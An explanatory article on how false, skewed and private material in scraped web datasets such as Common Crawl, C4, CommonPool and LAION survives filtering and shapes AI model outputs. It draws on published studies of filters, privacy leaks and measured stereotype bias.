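# How Errors and Bias in Scraped Web Data Reach AI Outputs and Harm People

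## Scraped data, error and bias: what the terms mean

Web scraping is the automated copying of content from websites, usually without asking the people the content describes. AI developers scrape on a vast scale because models learn from examples, and no other source offers as many. A chatbot learns to write from trillions of words, most of them from web pages. An image generator learns what a nurse or a wedding looks like from billions of pictures and the text that appeared with them online. A model's training corpus is the collection of text or images it learns from.

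The people who wrote the scraped web pages were selling things, arguing, reporting news or filing public records, and very few had machine learning in mind. Some pages contain false statements, some portray groups of people in lopsided ways, and some expose private details. The data journalist Meredith Broussard says in Scientific American's *Your Personal Information Is Probably Being Used to Train Generative AI Models*, "It's bias in, bias out." The word "bias" can mean a systematic gap between a measurement and the true value, as in statistics, or an unfair leaning against someone, as in everyday speech. A corpus can have either kind without the other, and there are several steps between the corpus and anything a user sees.

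### From a web page to a product

The path from web page to AI output starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, and a scraper, which downloads the pages' content. Together they can reach almost anything that is not behind a login, including blogs, company sites, news, government pages and voter-registration databases.

Common Crawl, a nonprofit, does much of the publicly documented web scraping. Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded it in 2007 to give researchers and small firms the kind of web data that only search companies had. Its archive holds over 300 billion pages. The latest crawl took two weeks and captured 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About a third of the addresses were new to the archive. In 2019, Google built C4, a well-known training dataset, from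 a single Common Crawl snapshot. A year later, OpenAI took more than 80 per cent of the text used to train GPT-3 from the archive, according to Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024).

Baack interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer, and both rejected the common description of the archive as a copy of the internet. Since 2017, software has chosen the pages almost entirely by a score called harmonic centrality. To score a site, the software finds the fewest links, *d*, needed to reach it from each other site, and adds up the values of 1/*d*. If three sites link to it directly and ten more reach it in two links, it scores 3 + 10 × ½ = 8. The crawler copies more pages from high-scoring sites, and sites that few others link to tend to be left out. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) points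 out that these include the sites of communities already marginal online. English dominates the archive, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to serve it their English version. Facebook and the *New York Times* block the crawler. The staff fight spam but do not otherwise curate the archive. The director told Baack that a researcher measuring hate speech needs it left in, so sorting the content is the job of whoever uses the archive.

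Developers therefore filter scraped data before training on it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its data as well as its models. The team began with 104 Common Crawl releases containing 252.6 billion documents. They filtered out spam and adult sites, documents of unusual length, documents with too many symbols or too much repetition, and documents not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. The team then used a classifier to score each page for quality, discarded low-scoring pages and repeated some of the best up to seven times. The final mix contained 3.15 billion web pages, roughly one for every eighty original documents, and these pages supplied 76 per cent of its text.

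Common Crawl is also a source for image datasets. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, was made. CommonPool's makers took image addresses from Common Crawl along with the alt-text, the short description that a website attaches to a picture for people who cannot see it, and used the alt-text as the caption. They released only a table of links and text, so each group that uses CommonPool downloads the pictures itself.

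Pretraining comes next and is the first and largest training stage. Developers feed a language model the corpus, and at each point the model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. Software compares the prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token more likely next time. Image models learn to match pictures to captions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The procedure never checks predictions against facts about the world, so correctly predicting the last word of a false sentence counts as a success.

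Developers then use post-training to shape how the model responds, through example answers, judgments about which of two answers is better, and rewards for outputs that pass some check. The boundary between the stages is blurry. The Olmo team ran a further round of training between them on 100 billion tokens. Nearly 9 per cent of those tokens were synthetic questions and answers derived from Reddit and Wikipedia, so this round reused some web content in reworded form.

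Finally, the developer builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Web access lets a page's content reach users without first being used in training. Olmo 3's web corpus stops at 31 December 2024, but a product with a search tool can fetch the current version of a page. Deleting the page stops the product from fetching it but doesn't change a model already trained on it.

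Few developers document all this as the Olmo team did. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, says it is rare for projects to release their data and code along with their weights. Some large companies run their own crawlers. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) says its crawler gathered text, images, audio and video from January 2024 to June 2026. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, in filings under a California law, also list synthetic data and data from business partners, users and paid contributors, but do not name any datasets.

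### Five flaws under one name

"Bad data" covers at least five things, and each calls for a different check.

| Flaw | Example | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about a person | A forum post names the wrong man as the driver in a crash | The facts about that man |
| Wrong label or caption | Alt-text reads "nurse" under a photograph of a surgeon | What the picture shows |
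| Group portrayed unlike reality | Women are 40 per cent of a country's doctors and 15 per cent of the doctors in the corpus | Population statistics |
| Faithful record of an unjust reality | Text about a town's engineers is all about men, because employers there refused to hire women | A norm of fairness |
| True information in the wrong place | A patient's scan turns up on the open web | The setting in which the patient shared it |

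False statements and wrong captions are both inaccuracies. Each misdescribes a particular person or thing, and someone who knows the facts can identify and correct the error. Some captions are harder to correct because they mix description with judgment. If a caption reads "Suspicious man at bus stop", there may be no fact about the man that settles whether it is wrong.

Researchers use the term representation skew when a corpus as a whole portrays a group inaccurately. Every sentence about doctors may be true, yet the corpus may show far too few women. The linguist Emily Bender told Scientific American that the skew begins before any data is scraped, because the people who can post online lean wealthy and Western. Measuring skew also requires choosing a population to compare with, since a corpus that matches doctors in the United States can still misrepresent doctors worldwide. A corpus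 can also include the right proportion of women doctors but skew how they are portrayed, for example by mentioning them mostly in articles about juggling work and children.

The table's example of the all-male engineers differs because the text agrees with the statistics, so nothing in it needs correcting. The complaint is about the conduct of the town's employers and what a model will do with an accurate record of it. It rests on a view of fairness that other people may dispute.

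Accurate information can still be misplaced. An artist found a private diagnostic image of herself in LAION, a web-scraped image collection that developers have used to train image generators. The image was genuine, but she objected to its being there. The best-known account of such cases is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence. If the same information reaches an employer, the flow violates the norms of the clinic, even though the information is still true.

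Hong and colleagues review legal scholarship on "practical obscurity", the protection people have when facts about them are technically accessible but scattered and hard to find. A scraper that gathers billions of pages into one collection removes this protection, which a person reading one old forum post does not, even though each page is as public as it was before. Common Crawl's director gave Baack the opposing view, that if a person may read a web page, a machine should be able to read it too. That argument is persuasive for an encyclopedia article or a press release, which was written to reach as many readers as possible, but much weaker for material that was public only in the sense that nobody had restricted access to it.

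Some developers already use a rule of this kind. When the Olmo team (Ettinger and colleagues) screened PDF documents for personal information (information about an identifiable person), it found that it had to consider the type of document. A conference paper and a bank statement may both contain a name and an employer, but only the conference paper is meant for the public. To decide which documents to remove, the team asked whether their type was "intended for public dissemination". Like Nissenbaum's theory, this rule depends on the setting in which information appears rather than on whether the information is true, but it is cruder because it applies to whole classes of document and ignores who will receive the information.

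### One dismissed charge

In an invented example, police charged Nora Telfer in 2015 with stealing from the shop where she worked, and a regional newspaper reported the charge. Eight months later a court dismissed it. The newspaper did not report the dismissal, and its original article is still online.

Whether the article is inaccurate depends on its tense. "Police charged Telfer with theft in 2015" will always be true, but "Telfer faces trial for theft" stopped being true on the day of the dismissal. Even if every sentence is like the first, many readers will believe that she stole.

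Crawling can make this worse. Many sites link to a newspaper, while the record of the dismissal may sit in a PDF on a court website, and Common Crawl rarely collects PDFs and takes only a sample of pages from any site. Suppose the newspaper later adds a line about the dismissal. When the Olmo team's software found near-identical documents, it kept the copy with the latest crawl date, so the corrected article would survive only if the crawler collected it after any uncorrected copies on other sites.

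The same episode could also involve the other flaws. A website that posts arrest photographs might caption Telfer's "convicted thief", which is a wrong label. The newspaper might report charges against members of her ethnic group more often than the same charges against others, which is representation skew. Or the newspaper might report every charge impartially, but in a town where police charge her group more readily for the same conduct, so its coverage would accurately record unjust policing.

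It also matters who is reading. In the week of the arrest, neighbours could learn from the report what had happened and keep an eye on the police and the court. Ten years later, a landlord types Telfer's name into a chatbot and gets the same sentence. Courts sit in public for good reasons, and those reasons support keeping the whole record where people can consult it, but they give little support to showing a landlord the arrest without the dismissal.

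The problems also need different repairs. Adding the dismissal makes the article complete but leaves Telfer's name in circulation beside the word "theft". Deleting the article restores only some of her obscurity, because text scraped in 2018 is "forever going to be available", as Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI told Scientific American. Neither repair would change how the newspaper covers Telfer's ethnic group or how the police treat it.

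### A corpus that matches the job statistics

Suppose 80 per cent of a country's engineers are men, and so are exactly 80 per cent of the engineers in a corpus of its web pages. The corpus matches the country just as exactly for every other occupation, every statement in it is true, and it contains nobody's secrets. By the count, its representation skew is zero.

A model trained on this corpus will still learn an association, a statistical link between engineering and men. That association is appropriate for some uses. If a student asks what share of the country's engineers are women, the right answer is 20 per cent, and rebalancing the corpus to half and half would push the model towards a wrong answer. But an employer sorting job applications cannot fairly hold the proportion of women in the profession against an applicant whose degree and ten years of experience already establish that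 she is an engineer.

So people who want models to mirror the world and people who want models to correct it are often thinking of different uses, and to that extent both can be right. But they can still disagree about the same use. When a user asks an image generator for "an engineer" without specifying a sex, the generator has to pick one. Over a hundred pictures, it could draw eighty men, to match the proportion of the country's engineers who are men, or fifty, to avoid giving children the idea that engineering is for boys. Both policies are reasonable, and more data would not settle which to choose.

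### Discrimination and privacy infringement

Discrimination, in ordinary terms, means treating people worse, or leaving them worse off, because of a group they belong to and without a good justification. American law distinguishes two kinds. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a rule or test that looks neutral burdens a protected group more heavily without sufficient justification, regardless of intent.

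Privacy infringement means collecting, revealing or using information about an identifiable person in a way that breaks the expectations under which it was shared, even if the information is true. False information about people is a separate concern, which European data protection law addresses through an accuracy duty. Organisations must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong.

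"Personal data" is the European legal term for any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, wherever it came from. California's privacy statute is narrower because it excludes "publicly available" information, which includes what a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public through widely distributed media. As Hong and colleagues describe the two laws, the article about Telfer would probably fall under the European law but not the Californian one.

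The two harms can also affect different people. Hong and colleagues distinguish the data subject, the person a piece of data is about, from the model subject, the person a model makes a decision about. Telfer is a data subject, and she can complain about a specific page. A woman whom a hiring tool ranks low because its underlying model links engineering with men is a model subject. She may never have appeared on the web, in which case the corpus contains nothing about her that she could ask anyone to correct or delete.

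## How flaws enter and survive the making of a web dataset

Much false and private material survives the filters that developers run on scraped pages before training, because the filters test for other things. C4, which Google built from one Common Crawl snapshot, is an early and typical example. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) lists C4's filtering rules, none of which checks whether a sentence is true or whom it is about. Google's software deleted any line that lacked a closing punctuation mark or had fewer than three words. It then discarded pages that had fewer than five sentences, contained dummy text or any word on a list of obscene words, or were scored below 99 per cent English by a language detector.

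The newspaper report of Nora Telfer's theft charge would pass every test. The court's record of the dismissal could easily fail, because a table row reading "Telfer, N., dismissed" doesn't end in a full stop. A rule meant to remove text that isn't natural English would then keep the accusation and delete the correction. FineWeb, a newer dataset of 15 trillion tokens, uses C4's other quality rules but not the one on punctuation, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

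### Collection and extraction

Some geographic skew is present from the start. Dodge and colleagues looked up the server locations of 175,000 C4 pages and found that 51.3 per cent were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 per cent as many. The real gap is probably smaller, because a business in Lagos may rent a server in Virginia.

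Extraction, which turns a web page into plain text or a captioned picture, can also add errors. Google Patents contributed more text to C4 than any other website. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, and Google machine-translates patents that have no English text. For older patents, software had to read scans of the paper originals, a process that misspells some words and skips others. C4 contains the resulting mistakes, which were not in the original patents.

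Extracting photographs from a website can expose information that a visitor to the site would never see. Cameras write data called Exif tags into image files, sometimes including where the picture was taken. The tool for downloading CommonPool, the public set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, copies these tags into the dataset. When Hong and colleagues re-read the location tags of about 5,000 pictures, 28.6 per cent gave a precise latitude and longitude, and about 6 per cent of those pictures also included someone's full name.

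### Identity documents and résumés in CommonPool

CommonPool's makers tried to clean the dataset. They discarded pictures and captions that software flagged as toxic or sexual, and ran a face detector so that the download tool could blur faces. Hong and colleagues tested how much personal information was left. In April 2025 they tried to download a random sample of 12.8 million picture-caption pairs, one in every thousand, but about a fifth of the links failed. They used software to read text in the pictures and to flag names and identity numbers, then checked the flagged material by hand because the software often mistook random digits for account numbers.

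The team found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and US social security numbers. One social security number was in a military document posted on social media from an account in the person's own name. CommonPool's copy came from a different image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it. Another picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition.

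Résumés were common enough for the team to estimate their total number. A keyword search produced 3,634 downloadable pictures, of which 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not an obvious fake. The team then looked for each person online and found 168 documents in which at least three details, such as a job title and a university, matched a LinkedIn profile or similar page. Multiplying by a thousand gives an estimate of 168,000 for all of CommonPool, with a margin of error from 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the count leaves out résumés that the keywords missed and people with no public profile.

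Résumés are a harder case than credit cards because many people post them for strangers to read. But they post them for employers, and some of these résumés listed the applicant's disability, religion or criminal record. Some also gave the birth dates of the applicant's children or the phone numbers of referees.

Deduplication removed few of the copies. CommonPool's makers removed repeated links and captions, and later removed pictures that matched their test sets, but two copies of the same picture could remain if they had different addresses. Twenty of the 168 résumés had duplicates on other image-hosting sites. Text datasets have similar gaps. FineWeb's makers removed near-duplicates only within each crawl, so if Common Crawl collected a page in March and again in June, both versions could remain.

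### How a 90 per cent detector misses 100 million faces

A face detector's recall is the share of real faces it finds. CommonPool's makers chose a free detector called SCRFD, which had a recall of 90.5 per cent in their own test. Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, scored 93.8 per cent. SCRFD therefore missed about one face in ten, and at that rate the number of missed faces grows with the number of faces in the dataset.

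In a random sample of 100,000 CommonPool images, the face detector SCRFD flagged about 25,000 as containing faces. About 76 per cent of its detections were correct, so roughly 19,000 of those images contained a face. If SCRFD caught 90.5 per cent of the images with faces, there were about 21,000 such images and it missed about 2,000. At that rate, it would miss about 256 million images with faces in the full dataset, which is 128,000 times larger. This estimate is rough because it applies error rates for individual faces to whole images.

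Hong and colleagues counted more cautiously. They ran Rekognition on the same 100,000 images and inspected by eye the 1,445 in which it found a face and SCRFD found none. Of these, 854 showed real people, and the rest were drawings or false alarms. That scales up to 109 million images in the full dataset, with a margin of error from 100 to 119 million. The count excludes faces that both detectors missed and group photographs in which SCRFD detected only some of the people.

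Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels (a 20-by-20 square), and many would be hard to recognise. Still, 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 showed a child under 13.

Anyone downloading CommonPool can also turn off the face blurring with a setting, and the release includes the coordinates of every detected face, which would help someone who wanted to cut out and collect the faces. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced CommonPool, reports that models trained on the blurred images still classified people's race and gender well above chance. The models may have used hair, clothing and captions, or faces that the detector missed.

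### Opt-outs and old crawls

A website can ask crawlers to stay away by posting a file called robots.txt. Common Crawl obeys these files, but a new instruction affects only later crawls, not the archive of earlier ones. CommonPool draws on crawls from 2014 to 2022, and many sites began to restrict scraping for AI only in 2023.

Each user downloads the images afresh from CommonPool's table of links, which in principle gives a second chance to respect site owners' refusals. But the download tool does not check a site's current robots.txt. It follows only opt-out tags attached to individual images, so an owner who has already opted out for the whole site would have to do so again for each image.

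Some owners block the tool directly. In April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the links in the sample failed. About a third of these failures were dead links, and in 19 per cent of them the site refused permission. New users cannot get the pictures behind the failed links, but the captions remain in the table and earlier users still have their copies. Hugging Face, the site that distributes CommonPool, had counted 2.2 million downloads of the dataset and its subsets.

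People can search the dataset through a removal tool linked from Hugging Face, but only if they know the dataset exists and suspect they are in it. Asking the curators may not help. When someone wanted leaked medical records removed from LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor, one of its creators replied that the website hosting them was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". That is true, but users' software finds the images through the curators' table. The curators can also delete entries. After a researcher found child sexual abuse images through LAION-5B in 2023, the curators withdrew the dataset, and in 2024 they released a version without the links to those images.

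### Blocklists

The list of obscene words used to filter C4 began as a way to keep a search engine from suggesting them. C4's filter removed any page that contained even one listed word. By Dodge and colleagues' figures, this rule cut the dataset from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of 8 per cent, but removed 21 per cent of the text. Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word.

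When the team grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, only 31 per cent fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages mentioning sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The team read a sample of 50 removed pages and found that 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Most of these pages were therefore sexual or offensive, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

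The team also used software to sort pages by dialect. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. These percentages are not fully reliable, because the software learned dialects from tweets and the list includes a slur that some Black speakers use among themselves. The same word could therefore get a page classified as African American English and then deleted.

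The list also accounts for only a small part of the shortage of text in African American English. After filtering, 0.07 per cent of C4's pages were in the dialect. Restoring the pages the list deleted would raise that to about 0.11 per cent, so most of the shortage comes from other filtering steps, from who publishes web pages, or from the software failing to recognise the dialect.

Some newer datasets block whole sites instead. They often use UT1, a blocklist usually used to control internet access in schools. Its adult section has about 3.7 million entries, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) adds its own rules to UT1 and reports that the resulting list includes many harmless sites, because catching harmful sites took priority over sparing harmless ones.

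### What counts as quality

A quality classifier is software that learns to distinguish approved texts, such as Wikipedia articles, from ordinary web pages, then scores other pages by how closely they resemble the approved texts. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose pages filters remove. They collected 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, then ran ten quality and language filters on a sample page from each site.

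One of these filters followed the method used for GPT-3, scoring pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit. Deleting the lowest-scoring tenth of pages would remove 33 per cent of home inspectors' pages. Keeping only the top tenth would retain 38 per cent of news correspondents' pages. Both figures would be 10 per cent if scores were unrelated to occupation. Home inspectors' pages can score low even when they are well written, because few books or encyclopedia articles resemble an advertisement for a damp survey.

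Not every expected bias appeared. Pages linked to lower-prestige jobs scored slightly worse, but individuals' pages fared better than organisations' pages, and a country's wealth made no significant difference. Geography mattered more for the language filters, one of which was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as a page from Northern Europe, although every page in the study had already passed an English test. Some pages mixed English with another language, and on others the software misclassified local names as foreign text. Lucy and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Suchin Gururangan and others, in which the type of filter used for GPT-3 favoured high-school newspapers from wealthier, more educated and urban areas.

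Such filters improve test scores, which gives developers a good reason to keep using them. In a newer version of the method, a language model grades sample pages and a classifier learns to imitate the grades. FineWeb-Edu, made this way, keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens by selecting pages that look educational. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared it with DCLM, a filtered dataset with more conversational text. Training on FineWeb-Edu gave better results on academic tests, while training on DCLM gave better results on two tests of common sense. The grading model also introduces its own biases, as *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) acknowledges of a similar approach.

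Quality filters may do more than toxicity filters to exclude some groups' language. *SLAyiNG* (2025) measured how well a small model predicted sentences containing queer slang. The results correlated with the scores a quality filter gave those sentences, but not significantly with their toxicity scores. This is a correlation in one model, so it suggests that quality filtering affected the results but does not prove it.

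Being filtered out is not always a loss. Lucy and colleagues note that some people would rather not have their writing in a training corpus at all. A filter that rejects their writing keeps it out, which opt-out tools often fail to do.

### LAION at two sizes

Image datasets often rely on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches a picture. The makers of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million image-caption pairs, discarded every pair that scored below 0.3. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) objected that CLIP was known to link Black people's faces with words such as "thief", and that filtering with it could pass such links on to the new dataset. According to Lucy and colleagues' summary, *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that CLIP filtering also excluded data from LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates.

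LAION later released LAION-2B-en, with 2.3 billion English pairs. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether greater size dilutes bad examples, as some developers expect. They ran 16 million captions from the two datasets through an automatic hate-speech detector, which flagged 0.298 per cent of captions in the smaller set as hateful, targeted or aggressive, and 0.344 per cent in the larger.

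With samples this large, chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise. The detector does make mistakes, such as scoring a caption as aggressive when it was a joke begging readers to tell a man to burn his trousers. Such errors should affect both datasets, so they cast more doubt on the measured level of hateful text than on the rise. The cause of the rise is less clear. LAION lowered the CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that this looser filter may have let in the extra hateful text. Filtering by image alone does not solve the problem either, because it leaves some harmful captions in place (Birhane 2023, *Into the LAION's Den*).

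The team then compared two image models of identical design, one trained on each dataset. They used 597 portraits of paid volunteers in matching grey T-shirts, 197 of whom were Black. For each portrait, each model chose the best of eight captions: "a photo of" a human being, an animal, a gorilla, a chimpanzee, an orangutan, a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person. The model trained on the smaller dataset chose "criminal" for 14.0 per cent of the Black men, compared with 77.4 per cent for the model trained on the larger one. For Black women, the figure rose from 21.2 to 41.3 per cent. But accuracy on a standard object-recognition test also rose, from 73.9 to 75.4 per cent, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen an improvement.

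These are large changes, but each percentage is based on about a hundred faces, and the model must choose among eight captions, seven of them insulting. Because the portraits are so alike, a small shift in how the model scores "criminal" could change the captions it picks for many of them at once.

In a follow-up with 14 models, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) found that moving to the larger dataset raised the probability of Black men being labelled "criminal" by 65 per cent in the larger models but lowered it by 20 per cent in the smaller ones. They warn that a different choice of labels could easily reverse the findings, and that training details they could not control probably played a part. But in every model and at both dataset sizes, Black and Latino faces were more likely than White and Asian ones to be labelled "criminal". *Person-Centric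 Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises a different comparison, which found that the larger dataset doubled gender skew in the models trained on it. More data therefore does not reliably average out prejudice, but this evidence does not show that it always makes prejudice worse.

### The case for keeping toxic text

Some developers respond by avoiding the roughest sources. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch dataset, leaves out Reddit and general Common Crawl text for this reason. But a model trained without abusive text may be worse at recognising abuse. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing the most toxic 9 per cent of a corpus cut a measure of toxic output by 18 per cent and the ability to identify toxicity by 1 per cent. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that removing toxic sentences also lowered measured bias in small models.

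In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that some toxic training text can make a model easier to correct later. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the corpus. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic and used software to rate its output from 0 to 100, where lower is better. The table gives results for prompts about minority groups and disabled people.

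| Correction | Trained on C4 alone | Trained with 10 per cent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone, but it was less toxic with every correction in the table. The largest gains came from steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes. A concept corresponds roughly to a direction *v* in a many-dimensional space inside the model, and steering pushes the activity away from the direction for toxicity. This works badly if that direction overlaps with those of other concepts, because the push disturbs them too. Li and colleagues measure a concept's overlap as the largest value of |*v* · *w*|, where *w* is the direction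 of any other concept and each direction has length 1. The overlap is 0 if the concept shares nothing with the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy model, the overlap for a rare pattern fell as the team added more examples of it. They infer that 4chan posts give a model a concept of toxicity that overlaps less with other concepts.

Steering a model to be less toxic also makes it worse at predicting ordinary text. But the 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the C4 model with strong steering (16.3 against 19.8) and better at prediction. The benefit from steering shrank when 4chan text made up more than 10 per cent of the training data.

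The finding is a good reason not to assume that deleting toxic text always helps. It applies best to a developer who corrects the model and controls how people use it, because the model is more toxic if it is released uncorrected. C4 had already been filtered with a blocklist, so the experiment is no evidence for deleting medical pages or discussions of same-sex marriage. The team also measured only toxicity. A model can learn to avoid abusive language because it is recognisable, but a false accusation or a home address can appear in polite prose.

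## How patterns in text become a model's preferences

During pretraining, software scores each of a language model's predictions by how much probability the model gave to the token that follows. Suppose the words "The nurse said that" appear 100 times in a corpus, 75 times before "she" and 25 times before "he". If the model gives "she" the probability *q* and "he" the remaining 1 − *q*, its average penalty is

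−0.75 log₂ *q* − 0.25 log₂ (1 − *q*)

The penalty is 1.00 if the model treats the two pronouns as equally likely (*q* = 0.5), 0.81 if *q* = 0.75 and 0.94 if *q* = 0.9. It is lowest when *q* equals the proportion in the corpus, 0.75. Training therefore pushes the model to match the frequencies in its text. However, a finished model's outputs can be more lopsided than its data, which is called amplification.

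The same procedure teaches the model that "Paris" follows "The capital of France is". The penalty does not distinguish a frequency that reflects geography from one that reflects hiring practices or the habits of novelists, so prediction alone does not let a model tell a stereotype from a fact. A web corpus also contains essays about stereotypes, and a model trained on them can explain that many nurses are men. But it learned that explanation as another likely sequence of words, and can produce it while still giving "she" a probability of 0.75.

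### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts are a poor guide to which words belong together, because a common word like "the" appears alongside everything. Researchers often use pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so if their occurrences were independent:

PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [ P(*u*, *v*) / (P(*u*) × P(*v*)) ]

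If "nurse" appears in 1,000 of the million sentences in a corpus, then by chance it should appear in one in every thousand sentences that contain "she", and in the same share of those that contain "he".

| Pronoun | Sentences with the pronoun | Expected to include "nurse" | Actually include "nurse" | PMI with "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 100,000 | 100 | 300 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 |
| he | 200,000 | 200 | 100 | log₂ ½ = −1 |

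A PMI of zero means that two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and each extra point doubles the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrences. The PMI with "nurse" is 2.58 points higher for "she" than for "he", so a sentence with "she" is six times as likely to mention a nurse as a sentence with "he".

PMI doesn't depend on what the sentences mean. "She thanked the nurse" adds to the count for "she" and "nurse" even if the nurse is a man. A high PMI also doesn't show that the text is wrong, since most nurses in the country may well be women.

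### Word vectors

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (*Science*, 2017) that software can learn social associations from ordinary web text. They studied GloVe, a program that represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The vectors came from a corpus of 840 billion words, according to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019).

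The team adapted the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's associations from how quickly they react to pairs of words. They replaced reaction times with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To test a word such as "physics", they took its average similarity to a set of male words and subtracted its average similarity to a set of female words. A positive result means the word is closer to the male set.

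*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) recounts that word vectors for male terms such as "brother" and "grandfather" were closer to those for science words than their female counterparts were. European-American first names were closer to pleasant words than African-American ones. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used a larger word list and confirmed the result for names, but found no clear difference in pleasantness between men's and women's names, so the vectors did not reproduce every prejudice one might expect.

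Caliskan and colleagues also compared the occupations' distances from female names with US labour statistics, and concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". The vectors encoded a correct record of who does which job, but they also encoded associations about race that no statistic would justify, and nothing in the vectors distinguishes the two.

GloVe builds its vectors directly from counts of which words occur near each other, so the vectors unsurprisingly reflect those counts. A modern language model uses the whole preceding passage to make each prediction, and might in principle have learned subtler patterns than which words occur together.

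### When the preference appears

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied when modern models acquire such associations. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. Most came from Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and Pythia, an older model family built for research.

The researchers used two sets of test sentences, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106). A typical pair is "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each sentence and adjusts it for length. The model "prefers" the sentence with the higher adjusted probability. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, and 50 per cent is supposed to mean no overall leaning.

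In the Olmo 2 model with one billion parameters (another name for weights), the CrowS-Pairs score rose most sharply within the first 130,000 training steps, or about 7 per cent of pretraining, then stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining and post-training. Those steps are early in pretraining but still cover some 270 billion tokens. Most of the rise came even sooner. In a run with closely spaced checkpoints, the score went from 46.1 per cent before training to 57.7 per cent at step 20,000.

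How far a score has moved since training began is more informative than its distance from 50 per cent, because a model with random weights can already score well away from 50. Before training, the model preferred the stereotype in only 21 per cent of the pairs about religion and in 57 per cent of those about gender. Differences in length and spelling between the paired sentences are a likely reason. By step 20,000 the religion score had almost doubled to 41 per cent, which the usual reading would still count as leaning against stereotypes.

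Yahia and colleagues then checked whether the preferences followed word co-occurrence in each model's own corpus. For each test item, they counted how often the relevant words appeared within 40 words of each other in a sample of the corpus. They calculated the PMI for the stereotyped version and subtracted the PMI for the other version. For two sentences about a nurse that differed only in "she" and "he", the counts above would give 1.58 − (−1) = 2.58. Finally, they ranked the items by this difference and by the model's preference, removed the part of each ranking that word frequency and sentence length could explain, and correlated what was left.

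The models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly where their training corpus linked its words more closely. This correlation was positive and statistically significant from training step 2,000 onwards in both model families and on both tests, and it held for most individual types of bias. An untrained model showed no positive correlation.

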